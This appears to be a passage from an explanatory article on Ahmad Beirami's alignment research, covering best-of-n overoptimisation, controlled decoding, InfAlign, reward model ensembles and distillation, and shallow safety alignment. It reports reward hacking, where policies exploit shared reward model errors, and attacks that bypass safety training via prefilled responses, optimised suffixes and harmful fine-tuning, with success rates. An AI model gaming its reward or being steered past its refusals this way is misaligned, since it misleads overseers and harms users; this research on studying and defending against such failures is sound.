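All these results use the same reward to select responses and to evaluate them. In practice the reward model is sometimes wrong, and a larger n makes best-of-n more likely to select a response whose score is too high. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but gets a very high score. Such responses hardly affect the reward model's average error, yet there is a 63% chance that at least one appears in 1,000 draws.

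Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what this costs. They measured the reward model's typical error ε on the reference model's own responses, and used a number C to describe how far the reference model is from a good comparison model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward under best-of-n falls short of the comparison model's by at most about

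C/n + √n × ε.

As n grows, the first term falls because a good response becomes more likely, and the second rises because the extra draws expose more of the reward model's errors. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), while the smallest shortfall that any method could guarantee is proportional to ε. For an error ε of 0.001 and a C near 1, these shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

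They also designed a method that reaches the lower figure. It multiplies a response's probability by an amount proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, whereas the usual tilt grows exponentially with the reward. An overrated response therefore gets a limited boost. The strength of this limit is set separately from the number of draws, so drawing more responses no longer increases overfitting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's levelled off.

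Beirami's next paper on the subject, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), studied a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(γ × reward). Setting γ to zero is equivalent to sampling from the reference model, and as γ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

They tested it with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and used another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening the choice reduced the damage. Their theory also suggests that softening helps, but it compares upper bounds on the loss, and a method with a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily perform better. Their bound for ordinary best-of-n stays finite as n grows. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues,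 because the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any response instead of its average error.

Adam Block, a co-author of the 2025 challenge, gave a more direct reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which replaces expected reward with win rate. Multiplying every score by ten does not change which response best-of-n selects, but it changes the squared error used in the earlier analysis. Sriraman and Block instead measured how often the reward model puts a pair of responses in the wrong order. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the method from the 2025 paper can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose. They add that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly performed better or needed fewer draws.

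The disagreement is largely about what to measure. Win rate suits preference data, which record only which response was better, but it treats a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as equal losses. If the size of a mistake matters, the 2025 criticism still applies. In both analyses, best-of-n degrades when n is too large, and in practice it is hard to know how large is too large for a given prompt.

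### Controlled decoding

Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-n takes a lot of compute, and a user sees nothing until all n responses are complete. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), a Google project with Beirami as senior author, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues addressed this by scoring responses before they are finished. They trained a separate value function that takes a partial response and predicts the reward the full response would get if the reference model wrote the rest.

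One way to train the value function is to have the reference model complete many responses and use their final rewards as targets. The team's own version, CD-Q, instead trains the value of a partial response to match the average value after one more token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. This allows training on existing responses that the reference model didn't generate.

The value function can then steer the reference model at every token by shifting its probabilities towards tokens with higher predicted values. Another option is to work in blocks, drawing several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeping the one with the highest value and continuing from there. The user can start reading after the first block.

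Block-by-block selection was the more successful of the two. When the team rewarded response length, which is easy to measure exactly, choosing among 6 continuations per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. This makes sense because the choices accumulate, so three rounds of best-of-6 have a combined KL limit of 2.9 nats, the same as one round of best-of-50.

Results on human preferences were less impressive. The blockwise method clearly beat reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, and it beat IPO, a method that trains directly on preferences, on summaries. It did not match best-of-n on either task. The value function was probably part of the problem, since it matched human choices on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Smaller blocks let the first words appear sooner, but they also did worse.

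The separate value function makes the system flexible. It worked with two larger models from the same family without retraining, and the team could combine objectives while the model was running. Steering towards helpfulness made responses longer, so they added a length penalty, which kept responses near their original length but reduced the gain in helpfulness.

Beirami also worked on making generation faster. In SpecTr, a 2023 method he developed with Ziteng Sun and other Google colleagues, a small model drafts several continuations and a large model checks them in parallel. The rule for accepting tokens leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged, and the team reported roughly twice the speed of ordinary generation.

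### Calibrated rewards and InfAlign

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are often used together: developers train a model and then draw several responses from it. But standard training prepares the model to give one good response. If the system will return the best of four, a model that takes more risks may be better, since three poor responses do no harm when the fourth is excellent. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), with Beirami as senior author, aims to train a model for the way people will use it.

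They proved that, for any such sampling procedure, the standard alignment objective gives the right model if the reward is transformed in a certain way, so this doesn't require a new kind of training. Finding the ideal transformation for a large model is impractical, so they built a two-step approximate method.

The first step is calibration, which replaces each response's raw score with u, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts. When the team scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, the relation between score and rank varied considerably between prompts. After calibration, 0.9 always means that a response scores higher than 90% of the reference model's responses. In training, the team estimated u from 100 reference responses per prompt, which puts every estimate for a given prompt within about 0.14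 of its true value with 95% probability.

The second step transforms u to suit the sampling procedure. For best-of-4, the team used e^(10u). An improvement in u from 0.9 to 1.0 then counts about 55 times as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6, so training concentrates on the best responses. They used −e^(−10u), which concentrates training on the worst responses, to defend against an attacker who repeats a harmful request and needs only one bad answer.

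Because u has the same uniform distribution for every model without ties, the team could compare transformations by calculation, without training a model for each. The transformations they chose also worked well on PaLM 2, the Google model in their experiments. Compared with the best competing method, InfAlign improved the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. On harmlessness, it improved the win rate for the worst of several responses by up to 5%. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so gains of this size may not carry over fully to human users.

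For ordinary single responses, calibration without the second step gave better results than the competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar results on summaries. The team attributed this partly to less reward hacking.

In August 2025 Beirami argued that calibration also explains much of the gain from GRPO, a widely used training algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response relative to the others. It adjusts rewards using the group's average and spread, while InfAlign uses ranks, but both methods remove differences in reward scale between prompts.

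The InfAlign experiments give his argument some support. Balashankar and colleagues found that their calibrated training achieved about the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as GRPO, and that both came close to best-of-n. InfAlign used reference responses collected in advance, so it didn't have to draw a new group at every step. But similar results don't prove a shared cause, and the comparison used preference tasks, whereas DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. To test the explanation on mathematical reasoning, researchers would need to remove the calibration from GRPO and keep everything else the same.

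## Limits of reward models and safety training, and his views on research

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both push a language model towards responses that a reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Reward hacking means exploiting these mistakes to raise the score without improving the responses. One precaution is to combine the scores from several reward models, known as an ensemble, which helps if the models make different mistakes.

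### Ensembles of reward models

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested how well this works on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and summarising news articles without adding anything false. Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal, Alekh Agarwal and Jonathan Berant were the core contributors to this Google project, and Beirami was one of eight other authors.

The reward models were versions of T5, a Google language model, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, the team pretrained five copies from scratch on general text. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built ensembles of five.

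The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones predicted which Reddit summary people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of many responses. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared pretraining, and 40% of the time if they did not.

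When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a single draw. Models from other pretraining runs scored the improvement at 1.68 points, so about a quarter of the original figure was overrating. Models with the same pretraining scored it at 1.96 points, so their scores revealed less than half of the overrating.

The pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed because the preference data don't determine how a reward model should score unusual responses, so those scores depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Models fine-tuned from the same copy share the same quirks, and averaging their scores doesn't remove them. With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, an ensemble with different pretraining seeds had a win rate of 90.0% against the reference model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed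 only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The judge in that comparison was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the PaLM 2 evaluations also showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning. The better kind of ensemble takes a lot of compute because it requires five pretraining runs.

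Pretraining the reward models differently didn't remove the errors they all shared. In the data on helpful replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models, or with the whole ensemble, about half of the responses were lists. On the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because including less information leaves less room for error. Reddit summaries doubled in length.

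In each case, training had moved the responses far from anything in the preference data, and the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so combining their scores didn't reveal the error. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic earlier in 2023, but they used synthetic preference labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones for the Reddit and conversation tasks.

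### Reward model distillation

Some alignment methods do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Because the ideal aligned model is the reference model tilted by the reward, the two models' probabilities reveal that reward:

implied reward = β × log (aligned probability / reference probability) + constant

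The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two of them. DPO trains the model to give the preferred response a higher implied reward than the rejected one.

Fisch, Zayats, Beirami and colleagues examined a weakness in this approach in the 2024 Google paper *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. When each pair has only one label, a wider gap always fits the label better, so the gap can grow without limit. DPO also depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose both start with a probability of 1 in 100. If the preferred response falls to 1 in 10,000 and the rejected one to 1 in 10 million, DPO's objective improves, even though the preferred response is now a hundred times less likely. In a simplified setting, the team proved that a model can be optimal for DPO while giving almost all its probability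 to responses absent from the training data. A larger β does not prevent this.

Their remedy brings the reward model back. Reward model distillation first trains a reward model on the preferences, and then trains the language model to minimise

(reward gap − implied reward gap)²

over pairs of responses. The target is now a finite number: if the reward model puts two responses 2 points apart, an implied gap of 5 is as wrong as a gap of −1. With data that cover every possible response, this gives the same solution as the usual alignment objective. The reward model can also score all the training data in advance, which keeps the method nearly as simple as DPO.

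The reward model may still be wrong, so the team added a cautious version that uses several reward models. It aims to maximise improvement over the reference model as measured by whichever reward model shows the least improvement. A small set of reward models may not include a good one, but a very varied set will penalise almost any change and keep the language model close to where it started.

To test this, Fisch and colleagues created preference data with a known length bias. They labelled pairs of Reddit summaries with one reward model, whose preferences they treated as correct, then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20% to 80% of them. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO, and the ensemble was generally the best.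 When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

The ensemble worked well partly because the team knew length was the problem and varied it on purpose. An ensemble made from different stages of a single training run brought no improvement. On conversation data with no added bias, the ensemble method narrowly beat DPO, winning 49.7% of comparisons and losing 46.9%.

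More recent work has looked for ways to get this diversity with less computation. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained one reward model containing eight specialised parts, then merged them into a single ordinary network. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged model generally gave better results than ensembles of four reward models with different seeds. However, those ensembles started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison omits the stronger kind that Eisenstein and colleagues recommended. The judge was also trained on the same preference data as the models it judged. Fu and Xue still saw some reward hacking with their method, and they too warn that ensembles remain vulnerable when their members share biases.

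### Safety training and the first few tokens

A model can also satisfy its safety training with a shortcut. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how its responses begin. Xiangyu Qi led the work at Princeton with Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, and Beirami was one of three co-authors from Google DeepMind. The paper won the 2025 award from ICLR, one of three winners from an initial pool of 36 papers (ICLR, 2025).

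The team compared the aligned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the same models before alignment. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model would continue it much as the unaligned one would.

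In a second experiment, the unaligned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the team made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such words, so safety training can succeed just by making the model likely to start with them.

Standard training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example responses do not start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own responses, and if those nearly always open with a refusal, training almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer. In addition, the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making the first token a thousand times less likely makes the entire response a thousand times less likely,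 even if nothing else changes.

The first remedy was to train on examples that people don't write, in which the model begins a harmful answer and then refuses. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests, in half of the cases after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows how often different kinds of attack produced a harmful answer.

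| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Response already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement was largest for the attack that most resembled the training examples, and much smaller for attacks that used optimised text. On ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. GPT-4 rated how harmful the responses were, and only those with the worst rating counted as harmful, so the figures may exclude milder failures.

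The second remedy protects a model when someone fine-tunes it further. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in just six updates, and the first few tokens changed the most. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the new data. The team multiplied each token's effect on the update by

2 / (1 + r^b),

where r is the token's new probability divided by its original one, and b controls how strictly to limit the change. They set b to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight falls from 1 to 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. The opening therefore stays close to the original while the rest of the response can adapt.

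Full fine-tuning on the harmful examples produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this limit and 88.9% of the time without it. The limit also helped with harmless data. Training Llama 2 to summarise chats had raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, and the limit reduced this to 3.2% with little loss in summary quality. On school maths problems, however, Llama 2's accuracy was 37.4% with the limit and 41.7% without it, although Gemma's accuracy did not fall. The method suits companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because they control the training, but anyone with their own copy of the weights can leave the limit out. Qi and colleagues also cautioned that new attacks might get around both remedies.

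Later research supports the basic finding. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also found that safety training concentrates on early tokens, and traced this to a training signal that weakens at later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on average across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Standard DPO still had some effect at those positions, so "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the change occurs rather than a sharp cut-off.

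*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a response, then examines the model's internal state. At that point a simple classifier can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and the distinction becomes clearer as the response gets longer. The model's behaviour may therefore be shallow even when the information needed to stop is present throughout.

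### Views on research

In posts from 2025, Beirami often discussed how researchers should test and support their claims. He advised people working with language model prompts to begin with a single example and build a full pipeline only once that works. He also recommended starting with small models, because researchers can use them to rule out bad ideas quickly. Beirami (2025) wrote in August that his own alignment research "is driven by thinking about a ternary language model", meaning one with only three possible outputs. For example, his papers on guesswork and best-of-n use a three-letter source.

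Small cases can mislead if people forget the assumptions behind them. In September 2025, Beirami criticised a recipe for "provable" claims in which researchers add assumptions until they can prove a narrow result, then present it as broad and hide the caveats. The same criticism would apply to anyone who quoted his own theorem on why best-of-n is nearly optimal without saying that it assumes independent tokens. He has also joked that any reinforcement learning method, even with random rewards, works on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

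He holds senior authors responsible for catching such problems. He thinks a senior author mentoring a junior one must check every claim and hold back the paper until the evidence is good enough, and that anyone without the time or expertise to do this shouldn't take the role. He also argued that conferences should accept any paper that supports its claims and advances the field even slightly. He guessed that they would still accept only about 25% of submissions, so they wouldn't need to reject good papers to keep the rate low.

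An August 2025 podcast episode from Delta Institutes covered Beirami's move from information theory to machine learning and the lessons he had drawn from reinforcement learning. In October, the podcast The Information Bottleneck's *RL with Ahmad Beirami* (2025) discussed evaluation, problems with peer review, and why researchers should value deeper understanding over superficial improvements.

Beirami thinks academics are better placed than companies to pursue that understanding. In September 2025 he wrote that industry research had become focused on bets of three to six months, and urged academics to spread their efforts over projects of one to two years and five to ten years. He credited the mathematics of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with several years of progress, but said the field was now optimising workflows and agents. His own interests were then moving towards applications,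 and he was looking for ways to make agents reliable enough for everyday use. He does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation.

On 24 September 2025 he wrote that language models could produce mathematics new enough to publish, but not "the kind of math that would be consequential". That assessment was out of date by 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).
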